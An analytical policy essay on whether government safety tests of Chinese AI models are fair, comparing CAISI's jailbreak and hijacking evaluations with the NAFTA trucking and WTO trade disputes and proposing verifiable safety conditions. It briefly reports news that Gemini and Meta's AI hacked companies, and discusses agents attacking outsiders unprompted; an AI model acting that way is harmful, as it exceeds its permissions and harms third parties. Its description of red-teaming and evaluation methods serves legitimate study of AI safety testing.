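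It is fair to criticize Z.ai for disclosing nothing, because its customers then have to do the testing. But a lack of disclosure is weak evidence that a model is dangerous, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 turned out to be probably the hardest open-weight model to hijack. Developers' own claims also need checking. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its set in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on.

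Safety policies have not prevented incidents involving American firms' AI either. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites news reports from 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies and that Meta's AI had hacked another. CAISI's comparisons do not measure how often an agent attacks outsiders without being told to, which a buyer might care about more than what the agent says about Taiwan.

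### Unequal safeguards

In its GLM-5.2 tests of security and safeguards, CAISI used the American closed models as the public gets them, including any filters their developers add. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without such filters, because people who download the weights don't get any.

This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing between renting Opus 4.8 and running GLM-5.2 itself, but it doesn't show whether Chinese developers train less safe models. The invented figures below show the share of harmful requests that get answered, assuming a filter stops 80% of those each model would otherwise answer.

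| | Without a filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 40% | 8% |
| Open-weight model | 80% | 16% |

A tester who compares the products as people normally use them would find a tenfold gap, 80% against 8%. The gap is twofold in a like-for-like comparison. Most of the tenfold gap comes from the filter, which a company running the open-weight model could add itself.

This effect is probably large in real models, though its size is uncertain. A small independent auditor, Anzen Research, tested Kimi K3 in more than one configuration and found that the provider's filter, the model's reasoning channel and the framing of the scenario each changed the results several-fold. It said that reporting a single headline number for such models is misleading. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's or DeepSeek's hosted services might give different results from its tests of the weights. DeepSeek's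 app could therefore be safer or less safe than CAISI's figures suggest.

To answer the policy question, the comparison also needs to include American open-weight models. CAISI tested gpt-oss in 2025, but its summary combines the American models' jailbreak results into one figure. The American models it named in its 2026 safeguard tests were all closed (three versions of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5).

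The omission is the best point in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, an angry critique by the developer Eric Hartford. He argued that open models in general have fewer layers of protection than proprietary ones, and called gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but gave no figures. GLM-5.2's later success in resisting hijacking suggests that openness doesn't fully determine the result either. Hartford makes uncensored models and has an interest in defending them, but the missing comparison would be just as useful to someone who wanted to restrict all open models.

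### A government testing its rival's products

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American exports and decides on restrictions against Chinese firms. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The results covered only one Chinese developer, so they were not evidence about models from France or Canada.

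Hartford took this as proof that the evaluation was industrial policy. CAISI's later work makes that hard to defend. It found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks and called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An office that wanted only to discourage customers would have withheld both findings. The Commerce Secretary's remark went much further than the tests did, and readers can discount it and still accept the test results.

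Outsiders still cannot check some of CAISI's tests, because CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its hacking and biology questions private. If it published the questions, developers could train a model to pass them, and the biology questions could help people who want to cause harm. But Z.ai cannot dispute questions it has never seen. A tester from another country could examine the private questions without publishing them.

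### The same faults as in the truck data

Like the truck programs, CAISI's 2025 evaluation had too few participants to support a general prediction. It covered one Chinese developer, DeepSeek, and two American ones, so DeepSeek would have a one-in-three chance of ranking last even if country made no difference. The large gap is good evidence about DeepSeek's models of that period but almost none about Chinese developers in general.

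Chinese models differ widely. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, found far fewer unsafe answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and from MiniMax-M2.5 than from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Liu and colleagues found that the overall difference between countries in political refusals depended on which models they included.

Extra scrutiny probably made the participating trucks look safer, but it is more likely to lengthen an AI model's list of published faults. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems, but to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence arising from adversaries' systems only. Every model in the hijacking competition eventually failed, so a government that tests only foreign models for vulnerabilities will find some.

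People most often misuse these results by applying them to models or languages that were not tested. DeepSeek released V4 after CAISI's 2025 security tests, so those results do not describe it. Results in one language are also a poor guide to results in another. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by several governments' testers, safeguards against jailbreaks were generally weaker outside English, and on Kiswahili prompts the two tested models differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

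### A comparison that would settle more

A better study would begin by pairing each foreign model with a domestic one of similar ability and age, matching open-weight models with open-weight ones and hosted with hosted. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four public benchmarks, which shows that tests on this scale are feasible, though it used only English prompts.

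The number of developers matters more than the number of prompts, just as the number of carriers mattered more than the number of inspections. Suppose testers take three developers from each country and rank all six by safety. If country made no difference, the three Chinese developers would still rank as the bottom three 5% of the time, because that is one of 20 equally likely sets of places. With five developers from each country there are 252 sets, and the chance that the Chinese developers would rank as the bottom five falls to 0.4%. Ten thousand extra prompts would measure each model more precisely but would not change these odds.

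Testers would test each open-weight model twice, once without a filter and once with a filter that is the same for every model. They would also test hosted services as customers get them. If an American company agreed to turn off its filters, as companies have done for CAISI's capability tests, testers could also compare its unfiltered model with the unfiltered open-weight models.

Because hijackers change their methods, CAISI recommends updating evaluations to keep up and reporting results for each kind of attack. A fair comparison would test every model against the same number of tailored attacks. Coding requests would need a separate test in which reviewers count the severe flaws without knowing which model wrote the code.

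Before testing, the testers would publish their criterion for "less safe", for example twice the hijacking rate of the matched model in at least four of five pairs. They would report political censorship separately, so that a model's answers about Tiananmen could not lower its score for protecting passwords. They would also need to agree on which requests a model should refuse. American and Chinese experts could each write half of the questions, and the study could report the results for each half. A gap between the models that appeared in both halves would be hard to attribute to one side's norms.

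The joint test of K3 improved on an evaluation by one government, but trust in the results depends partly on who the testers are, and Britain is an ally of the United States. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a wider exercise by testers from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested agents in nine languages and had people check the automated grading. The list of participants included neither the United States nor China, which could make the results easier to trust. The exercise aimed to improve methods and tested only two models, far too few to compare countries, but the same group could run a larger study.

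Chatham House argues that Britain should rely on the technical credibility of UK AISI instead of copying American restrictions. That credibility would be most useful if the institute applied the same tests to American open-weight models and published the results in the same form.

No test can rule out a behaviour that appears only in conditions the testers did not try. A matched comparison could still show whether Chinese models are easier to misuse or hijack than similar American ones, but testers would have to repeat it as new models came out.

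## Can trade law tell a safety rule from a disguised barrier?

Trade tribunals can often tell when a rule burdens foreign suppliers more than safety requires, without deciding what the government's motive was. They review a rule much less closely when the government cites national security, as the United States does for Chinese AI. The method worked well in the trucking case because the United States defended its refusal on safety grounds and did not invoke national security.

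### How the trucking panel reasoned

Mexico asked for talks on December 18, 1995, the day the border states were due to open, and five arbitrators ruled a little over five years later. The NAFTA Arbitral Panel's *Cross-Border Trucking Services* (2001) considered the duties of national treatment and *most-favoured-nation treatment*. The second means treating suppliers from one foreign country no less favourably than suppliers from another. American officials examined each application from an American or Canadian carrier on its merits but refused to consider those from almost all Mexican carriers. The United States was therefore in breach of both duties unless it had a valid defence.

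The arbitrators began with the promise to open the border. An annex to NAFTA listed the restrictions that each country could keep and, for some of them, when they would end. Under a note in the annex, the end date overrides everything else in the entry. Nothing there made the date depend on Mexico improving its truck regulation, so the arbitrators held that the promise was unconditional. The United States knew about the weaknesses of the Mexican system when negotiations ended in 1992 and could have asked for a condition then. The arbitrators also held that a shortage of inspectors to send to Mexico was no excuse.

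The United States therefore needed an exception, and the arbitrators read exceptions narrowly because NAFTA's main purpose was to remove trade barriers. The main American defence was that NAFTA requires equal treatment only for suppliers "in like circumstances". The American lawyers said Mexican carriers did not qualify because Mexico's rules on inspections, licences and logbooks were less effective, whereas Canada's system was equivalent to the American one. The arbitrators agreed that the phrase allows different treatment for safety reasons, but they applied two limits from the older free trade agreement between the United States and Canada. The difference in treatment must be no greater than safety requires, and its effect must be equivalent to what domestic carriers face. They reasoned that if the phrase covered any difference between two countries' regulations, few service companies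 would qualify for national treatment.

This is the most debatable step in the ruling. The arbitrators treated "in like circumstances" as an exception, but the phrase is part of the duty because it defines which carriers to compare. If Mexico had needed to prove that its carriers were comparable, the United States would have had an easier case, but it would probably still have lost because it was already admitting carriers from the same regulatory system. About 150 Mexican-based carriers that claimed majority American ownership could operate freely in the United States, along with five Mexican-owned ones with older permits and one that crossed the country to reach Canada. Until 1999, American carriers could also lease Mexican trucks with their drivers.

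The United States also relied on NAFTA's general exception for measures "necessary to secure compliance" with laws on matters such as health and safety. The exception does not protect arbitrary discrimination or disguised restrictions on trade. Following WTO practice, the arbitrators read "necessary" as requiring a government to choose the reasonably available measure that conflicts least with its trade duties. The carriers already on American roads weakened the American defense here too, because they showed that officials could deal with safety without refusing everyone.

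The unanimous ruling still let the United States choose its own level of safety and reject every carrier that could not meet American rules. The United States could also use different inspection and licensing procedures for Mexican carriers, as long as it reviewed applications case by case, acted in good faith on a legitimate safety concern and complied with the rest of NAFTA. On that reasoning, Congress's later demand for audits in Mexico was probably lawful in principle.

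### Deciding the case without the motive

Mexico argued that the real reason for refusing to process applications was opposition from American labor unions. The arbitrators declined to consider this, quoting a WTO ruling on Chilean alcohol taxes that the intentions in legislators' minds are "not accessible to treaty interpreters". They did not need to establish a motive because NAFTA's duties concern how a government treats foreign suppliers, and the refusal was a matter of record.

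More surprisingly, the arbitrators also decided the case without evidence on safety. The day before the hearing, the United States asked them to appoint a board of scientific experts. They refused, and simply assumed that the American account of Mexico's weak rules and enforcement was correct, so the ruling does not show that Mexican trucks were safe. The United States lost because weak regulation in Mexico was a reason to check each carrier carefully, and it had not checked any of the carriers it turned away.

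Arbitrators who ignore motive can still consider evidence that a rule does not fit its stated safety reason. In the trucking case, they remarked that it was "unclear when, if ever," the United States would find Mexico's system good enough, objecting that the ban had no set condition for ending. They also noticed that the ban went further than its stated reason. The United States was refusing to let Mexicans own American-based trucking companies that carried international cargo, which NAFTA had promised. Its lawyers admitted that this part was not about safety and called it a "side show". A ban on Chinese AI has a similar mismatch if it is justified by data going to China but also covers copies that send no data there.

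The ruling had no direct force in American law. *U.S.-Mexico Dispute on Cross-border Trucking (2003)*, a note published by the American Society of International Law, says that the statute implementing NAFTA gives other federal laws priority when they conflict with the agreement. Mexico could only pressure Congress, which it eventually did with tariffs. The ruling also rested on a promise about trucks with a set date. The United States has made China no such promise about AI, so a Chinese complaint would have to rely on general WTO rules.

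### The necessity test and online gambling

The three most relevant WTO agreements are the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods; the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which covers services; and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which covers technical rules for goods, such as product standards. All three contain national treatment and most-favoured-nation duties. Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS list aims, including protecting life and health, that can excuse a breach.

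*US–Gambling*, decided in 2005, shows how these excuses work. Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean country with an online betting industry, challenged three American laws that banned remote betting services. The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from the organization's panels, found that the United States had promised to open this market. It treated the ban as a limit on the number of suppliers, equivalent to a quota of zero. The United States argued in its defense that the laws were necessary to protect public morals and public order.

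The WTO judges assessed necessity by weighing several things:

1. They asked how important the aim was. Preventing money laundering, fraud and underage gambling ranked very high.
2. They considered how much the measure contributed to the aim and how much it restricted trade.
3. They compared the measure with any less restrictive alternative that the complaining country had proposed. The alternative had to be realistic, without prohibitive costs, and it had to give the level of protection that the defending government had chosen.

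A defending government must make an initial case that its measure is necessary. If the other side then names a workable alternative, the government must show why that alternative would be inadequate, but it does not have to rule out every possible alternative in advance. A lower panel had held that the United States should first have negotiated with Antigua. The Appellate Body disagreed, because nobody can compare a ban with talks whose outcome is unknown. Antigua had offered no other alternative that the panel accepted, so the American laws passed the necessity test.

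This test is less strict than the one the trucking arbitrators applied, since they faulted the United States for not looking hard enough for alternatives. Mexico would probably have won under this one too, because it had asked for individual review of each carrier, which the United States already gave American and Canadian carriers.

The gambling laws failed at the last stage, the opening clause of Article XIV. Under that clause, a government cannot use the exception if it applies its measure as arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail, or as a disguised restriction on trade. Another American law, the Interstate Horseracing Act, appeared to let domestic companies take bets on horse races by phone or online, and the United States could not show that it banned remote betting on horses by domestic and foreign companies alike. Antigua also complained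 that several American betting firms had not been prosecuted, but the Appellate Body found too little evidence of unequal enforcement.

Antigua therefore won without showing that the United States wanted to protect its own betting companies. The judges accepted that the danger was real and that a ban was a reasonable response. They objected only to the exception that seemed to favour domestic firms. A government could lose in the same way if it banned foreign AI models for being easy to hijack but allowed the sale of domestic models with the same weakness.

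### Clove cigarettes and hidden discrimination

The TBT agreement deals with rules that look neutral. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that attract young people, but exempted menthol. According to ASIL's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, clove cigarettes had 0.1% of the American market, and the vast majority of imported ones came from Indonesia. A quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, most of which were made in the United States. Indonesia challenged the ban at the WTO.

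The Appellate Body's 2012 ruling compared Indonesian imports as a group with similar American products as a group. ASIL's *The WTO Appellate Body Outlaws Discrimination in U.S. Flavored Cigarette Ban* reports that the ruling relied on a finding that clove and menthol cigarettes are alike to young people who are starting to smoke. The ban clearly hurt the Indonesian group more. But a heavier burden on imports does not by itself break the TBT agreement, so the judges also asked whether the extra harm came "exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction" and whether the rule was even-handed.

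The United States defended exempting menthol by arguing that a ban would force the health system to treat millions of smokers in withdrawal and might create a black market. The judges did not accept that these reasons justified treating menthol differently from clove. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a post on a trade law blog, concludes that their scepticism about this distinction probably decided the outcome. Menthol also hides the harshness of smoke, so exempting it did not serve the law's aim of discouraging young smokers.

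Indonesia had also argued that the ban restricted trade more than necessary, but the lower panel rejected that claim, according to the campaign group Third World Network. So the United States could ban clove cigarettes to protect young people's health as long as it treated menthol consistently, for example by banning it too. Trade law allows governments to set strict rules if those rules also apply to domestic firms.

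GATT handles the same problem in a different order. *Questions on Impact of Cloves on GATT National Treatment* (2012), another post on the blog, points out that under GATT a rule that harms imports as a group breaches national treatment, even if something other than foreign origin explains the harm. The government must then justify the rule under Article XX.

### Is an AI model a good or a service?

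The answer decides which agreement applies, and a country's duties on services are much narrower than its duties on goods.

| | GATT | TBT agreement | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Goods | Technical rules for goods | Services |
| National treatment applies to | All imported goods | All imported goods | Only the sectors a country has listed |
| Most-favoured-nation duty applies to | All imported goods | All imported goods | Nearly all services |
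| A safety reason counts | As an exception (Article XX) | Within the discrimination test | As an exception (Article XIV) |
| AI example | Robot with built-in AI | Safety standard for self-driving cars | Chatbot on a foreign server |

A hosted model is fairly clearly a service, but it is hard to decide which kind. Countries wrote their lists of GATS commitments in the 1990s, and many used a 1991 United Nations classification that has no entry for AI. The agreement can still cover AI. In a dispute over audiovisual products, the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing recordings covered electronic distribution, whether or not that had been feasible when China joined the WTO. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing, and these might cover a general chatbot.

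A hypothetical case from the legal literature shows the limits of that argument. A country bars anyone without a licence from diagnosing illness and has no way to license an AI. A foreign company wants to offer an app that checks photographs of skin for cancer. The company could cite the country's commitment on data processing, but under the United Nations classification the more specific description applies, which here is medical services. If the country has not listed medical services among its commitments, the company probably has no right to enter the market. A chatbot that answers medical, legal and programming questions is harder to classify, and no tribunal has had to classify one.

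In another hypothetical case, a country adopts a rule that is neutral on its face and prohibits automated decisions on insurance claims. Its own insurers employ staff to decide claims, while foreign insurers operating there use AI, so the rule burdens foreign insurers almost exclusively. If the country has opened its insurance market, the foreign government could argue that the prohibition is a quota of zero, as in the gambling case. It could also argue that the rule breaches national treatment, but only if insurance run by AI is "like" insurance run by people. The country would answer that a machine should not refuse someone's claim. The foreign government could then point to German law, which allows automated insurance decisions but requires human review of a refusal. Under the necessity test, the country would have to show why the German approach is not good enough.

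AI built into a physical product raises fewer problems, because a car or a robot is plainly a good. Extra tests for foreign systems can also be reasonable. Volvo's system for detecting large animals at first failed to recognize kangaroos because of the way they jump, so the company trained it on film of them. Australia could require every car to pass a kangaroo test. Carmakers that had trained their systems elsewhere would find the test harder because their training data lacked kangaroos, not because the companies were foreign.

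Downloaded model weights are the hardest to classify. If they are a good, like software on a disc, GATT's national treatment duty applies automatically and covers rules on their use as well as their sale. If downloading them is a service, protection depends on each country's list of commitments. Neither protection may apply when an American company downloads a free Chinese model and runs it for American customers, because the Chinese developer sells them nothing and the company supplying the service is American. China might struggle to show that a ban harmed any Chinese supplier, even if it removed a Chinese model from the whole market.

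Most existing American restrictions do not raise these questions, because they concern what government agencies buy. The national treatment duties in GATT and GATS do not cover purchases for governmental use. A separate WTO agreement covers government procurement, but it binds only the countries that have joined it, and China has not joined.

### The security exception

GATT has a second kind of exception, for security, with a weaker check on abuse. Article XXI lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in circumstances such as trade that supplies a military establishment, or action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a matching clause. The TBT agreement does not, although it lists national security among the legitimate aims of a technical rule. The words "which it considers"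 support the American position that each country is the sole judge of its own security.

*Russia* (2019) was the first WTO panel ruling to interpret the clause. Ukraine had complained that Russia was stopping Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia answered that the panel had no power to review a security measure, and the United States, a third party in the case, called the issue "non-justiciable", meaning unfit for a court to decide. The panel rejected both arguments and held that the circumstances listed in Article XXI are facts a tribunal can check, because otherwise a country could escape its obligations simply by saying that it wished to.

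The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count unless they raise military or public order concerns. A country must also act in good faith, so it may not relabel its trade interests as security interests. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the country must explain what it is protecting.

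After that, the measure only has to be a plausible way of protecting the stated interest. The country itself decides whether the measure is necessary, so the tribunal does not look for less restrictive alternatives or ask whether domestic firms face the same rule.

Russia passed the panel's test easily. It described the emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest near a border, which the panel found just sufficient because the United Nations General Assembly had recognized an armed conflict. Ukraine argued that Russia was punishing it for a trade deal with the European Union. The panel called this only a partial explanation and allowed the measures because the deal was closely tied to the conflict. In *Separating the political from the economic*, Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen (2021) later tried to separate Russia's economic reasons from its security reasons, a separation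 the panel's test did not require.

Other panels ruled against the United States in December 2022 over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rule for goods from Hong Kong. In the Hong Kong case, the panel accepted that the United States was seriously concerned about events there but found that they did not amount to an emergency. The American government rejected the rulings and maintained that the WTO has no authority over national security.

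On this reasoning, the Pentagon's ban on Chinese AI would be legal even if trade rules covered it, because it concerns military supplies. A ban covering private companies would be legal only in an emergency. The United States could point to Chinese hacking or the threat to Taiwan, and China would answer that the two countries still trade heavily. If a panel found an emergency, even a ban on harmless uses would probably be legal, since the plausibility test excludes only measures with almost no connection to the danger.

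Newer agreements have dropped even the emergency requirement. The security clause in the USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, lets each country apply measures it considers necessary for its essential security, without listing any circumstances that a panel could check.

### What a ruling is worth in 2026

The Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, leaving too few members to hear a case. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that the United States is still blocking them. Countries can still ask for panels. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), which describes a November 24 meeting, reports that Brazil asked for one over extra American duties. But a government that loses can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no members, and the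 ruling then has no legal effect. The United States filed such appeals after the 2022 rulings. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) reported in late October that talks on reform had so far produced many ideas but little prospect of agreement.

The effect depends on which countries are in the dispute. China, the European Union and several dozen other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration, so a European complaint about China's AI rules could still end in a binding decision. The United States has not, so China could win before a panel over an American ban and still gain no right to retaliate. Mexico was better off in 2001, because NAFTA allowed no appeal.

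Trade rulings are also slow. Ukraine waited more than two and a half years from its complaint to the panel's report. AI developers replace their leading models several times in that period, so a ruling about a particular model would come too late to help its maker. A ruling would be more useful against a lasting ban on everything from one country.

### Two invented AI rules

Suppose a government is considering two rules, and a foreign country, X, objects to both. The first bans companies from selling, hosting or using any AI model developed in X, because X's government can order its companies to hand over data or plant hidden faults. The second requires a licence for every model above a certain capability, wherever it comes from. A public laboratory grants the licence if the model resists hijacking in the laboratory's tests and the provider shows who can read users' data.

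| Test | Ban on models from X | Licence for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Fails openly | Passes on its face, but may burden X more in practice |
| Necessity | Passes only if no test or audit would protect people equally well | Likely to pass if the tests match the danger |
| Opening clause | Fails if similar models from elsewhere stay on sale | Fails if domestic models get unjustified exemptions |
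| Security exception | Likely to pass in a serious crisis | Seldom needed |

The ban treats X's models worse than domestic models and those of other countries. For a hosted service, the comparison with other countries matters most, because the most-favoured-nation duty applies even if the government never listed AI services in its commitments. The government might argue that companies under X's control are not comparable with others, much as the United States argued that Mexican carriers were not in like circumstances. WTO tribunals mostly ask whether products or services compete with each other, so the government would probably have to make that argument under the exceptions.

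Under the necessity test, X would propose the licence as an alternative, and the government would have to show that tests cannot protect people equally well. In the earlier illustration, weak tests left a 2.6% chance that a rival's model was faulty, which the government could reasonably call too high. Much better tests made the model about as safe as a domestic one that had passed the weak tests. If the government lets that domestic model stay on the market, it can hardly call the risk from X's model unacceptable. A tribunal would therefore need to know how good the laboratory's tests are, and its ruling could change as the tests improve.

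Testing the model would not reveal who reads the data on a server in X. For hosted services, X would have to offer another safeguard, such as storing data outside X under an external auditor, and the government could reasonably doubt that this would withstand an order from X. That doubt does not apply to a copy running on a domestic company's own computers, so a tribunal would probably find a ban on such copies too broad unless the government could justify it by the risk of hidden faults.

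The licence is much easier to defend. Suppose eight of ten domestic models pass but only three of ten from X do. The rule then harms X's developers as a group. If the TBT agreement applies, this is lawful as long as the difference comes entirely from fair tests of a real danger. Under GATT or GATS, the government might need to rely on an exception, but it would have test results to support its case.

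Small changes could make the licence hard to defend. Suppose the government exempts models that already have five million users, because withdrawing them would disrupt too many people, and nearly all of those models are domestic. This closely resembles the menthol exemption, and a tribunal would ask why a model that is easy to hijack becomes acceptable once it is popular. A stricter test for open-weight models would be easier to defend, even if it fell mainly on X, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. The government would still have to show that the extra tests addressed that danger.

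The security exception can make a ban easier to defend than a flawed licence, reversing the usual order. A government that defends the licence on ordinary safety grounds must answer detailed questions about its tests and exemptions. If it instead imposes a ban and calls it a security measure during a serious crisis, it only has to show that the ban is plausible. This gives the government a legal incentive to cite security even when its main worry is a fault that laboratory tests could find.

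## How a state could set safety conditions that others would believe

A government that cites national security can restrict foreign AI without producing much evidence, but its trading partners then have little reason to believe it. Some people in the dispute would admit any foreign model that meets published safety conditions, rather than ban Chinese models or leave the market unregulated. The Just Security article that opposed a ban takes this position, and even Remler, who wants tight restrictions, has proposed a standard that any model could pass. Unlike a ban, such conditions give a foreign developer a way to gain access to the market. But a government can write conditions that no foreign developer will meet, so outsiders still have to judge whether it is sincere.

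### Why a costly condition is more convincing

A government's statement that it cares about safety is weak evidence of its motives, because a government that only wanted to protect domestic firms would say the same. Adopting a condition that such a government would have reason to avoid is stronger evidence, which economists call a signal. The invented scores below show how much two governments would gain from three policies.

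| | Ban on foreign models | Approval at the minister's discretion | Same published test for all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that wants safety | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Government that wants protection | 5 | 5 | −1 |

A safety-minded government prefers the test to a ban or ministerial approval because the test also catches unsafe domestic models. A protectionist government dislikes the test because domestic firms have to take it and then compete with every foreign model that passes. The protectionist government gains as much from ministerial approval as from a ban, since the minister can refuse every applicant.

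Now suppose that a government avoids retaliatory tariffs if others believe it, and that this is worth 3. If an approval procedure were enough to convince others, the protectionist government would adopt one and score 8 instead of 5, so such a procedure is no evidence of sincerity. Adopting the published test is evidence of sincerity, because the protectionist government would score only 2 by doing so, less than it gets from the ban.

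If being believed were worth more than 6, even a protectionist government would adopt the test, so outsiders could no longer infer a government's motive from that choice. Foreign developers would have little reason to mind, because they would still get a fair test.

The −1 depends on domestic firms having something to lose. If officials choose a test that every domestic model already passes, a protectionist government gives up almost nothing by adopting it, and a country without AI developers can't send this signal. The lack of a test is also weak evidence of bad faith, because a government may not have the money or trained people to run one. In 1995, for example, the United States had almost no border inspection stations for trucks.

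### What each design choice prevents

The most important choice is to put domestic models through the same test, because a protectionist would then have to burden domestic firms too. This also prevents one-sided searches for faults, such as CAISI's instruction to look for vulnerabilities only in adversaries' systems. Exemptions and enforcement also have to treat foreign and domestic models alike. American gambling laws failed at the WTO because they appeared to exempt domestic betting on horses.

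A government also has to name the harm and the level at which it will act. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware", and no test result could contradict that. A usable condition might be that an agent gives up a user's password in no more than 5% of the attacks in a published test. A stated threshold prevents officials from finding a new reason each time a supplier answers the old one. It also obliges them to act against a popular domestic model that exceeds it.

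Officials should fix the sample size and the decision rule before they collect any data. FMCSA set a target of 4,100 truck inspections in advance, but after the second program ended, the agency and the auditors still disagreed about how many carriers were enough. The rule should also cover what happens if too few suppliers apply. Otherwise a government can keep a market closed for lack of evidence while doing little to collect it. The government could instead extend the trial and ask suppliers why they did not apply. The truck auditors never asked carriers this.

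Heavy supervision can cause the shortage. Trinity, the carrier whose trucks averaged 16 border inspections a day, left the 2007 project after 79 days. To avoid this, a government can limit the number of tests per supplier, pay for them itself and promise lasting access to those that pass. The truck programs could not promise lasting access because they were temporary.

Independent assessors prevent a government or company from judging itself. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared the agency's inspections with those of an elevator company. If a sign said that the owner had inspected the elevator, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". An agency that both assesses safety and promotes the country's exports has a similar credibility problem.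 A government could assign assessors by lottery and pay them from a common fund, so that no developer chooses or pays its own. It could also include assessors from a third country.

An exit condition works best with an expiry date, which ends the restriction if nobody acts. The trucks stayed in the commercial zones partly because officials had to act to open the border, and lawsuits and spending laws could each delay them. With an expiry date, supporters of the restriction would have had to act to keep it. They might still renew it out of habit, so the law should require a new published finding for each renewal.

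An appeal can correct mistakes only if the people who hear it can examine the evidence. No court in the trucking cases decided whether the data showed that the trucks were safe. Appeals also have to be much quicker than trade rulings, and a panel of technical experts could decide within weeks.

Some evidence has to stay secret, such as a spy's report that a developer planted a hidden fault. The IAEA faced this problem after the Gulf War, when investigators found secret nuclear sites in Iraq and the agency decided to consider material from national intelligence services. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few of them see the material, and punished leaks. It also kept its own ability to check what governments told it.

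A state could adapt this by showing its evidence to a small panel that includes an expert the developer chooses from a list of people with security clearances. The panel would publish its conclusion but not its sources, and the restriction would lapse after six months if the evidence did not convince the panel. This is less persuasive than open evidence but harder to abuse than a minister's unsupported claim.

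### Certifying regulators instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford and two Microsoft employees, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries. It would work in four steps:

1. The organization sets minimum safety standards together with regulators and companies.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator licenses and inspects the companies there.
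3. The organization checks whether the law and its enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Certified countries refuse goods that contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them specialized chips.

Countries could require licences for training models with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country that could not afford a regulator could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Refusing imports from uncertified suppliers could itself be a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from them would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments acted to prevent it. The proposal acknowledges that the arrangement might unravel if one very large market left.

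The models for this are the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the aviation body, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this improvement. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering body's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but this measures whether countries adopted the rules, not whether the rules prevented money laundering. The powerful countries also had similar interests in safe aviation, whereas Trager and colleagues accept that these countries' interests in AI diverge.

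Certification is based on country of origin, but any country can have the restrictions lifted by meeting a set condition. It would still penalize careful developers for their government's failings. The trucking arbitrators rejected that reasoning when they held that weak Mexican regulation did not justify refusing every Mexican carrier. Trager and colleagues think the import bans would probably survive a WTO necessity test because the bans would follow agreed international standards. A banned country could reply, as Mexico did, that officials could examine each supplier individually. The proposal would be easier to defend if developers in uncertified countries could apply to the organization for inspection on their own.

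No such organization exists yet. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start one. The closest step so far is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, September 2026), a statement by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It asks companies to have their models independently evaluated, and asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Nobody signed for the United States or China, whose companies make most of the leading models.

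Other efforts are at a similar stage. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a November 9 pledge by governments and large AI companies to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to alert one another when something serious goes wrong. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported in October that the EU would keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance.

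### Accepting each other's test results

A more modest approach lets each country set its own rules but avoids repeated testing. Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts the results of another's *conformity assessment*, which is the testing, inspection or certification that shows a product meets a requirement. If ten countries each required the same $300,000 test, a developer selling in all of them would pay $3 million without mutual recognition and $300,000 with it.

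Many industries already use layers of checks to make test results trustworthy. A laboratory tests the product, a national accreditation body checks the laboratory, and accreditation bodies check one another through two international networks, IAF and ILAC. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending these networks to AI. A developer would earn one certificate for how it manages its AI work and another for the product. Both are necessary because a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a model that is easy to hijack.

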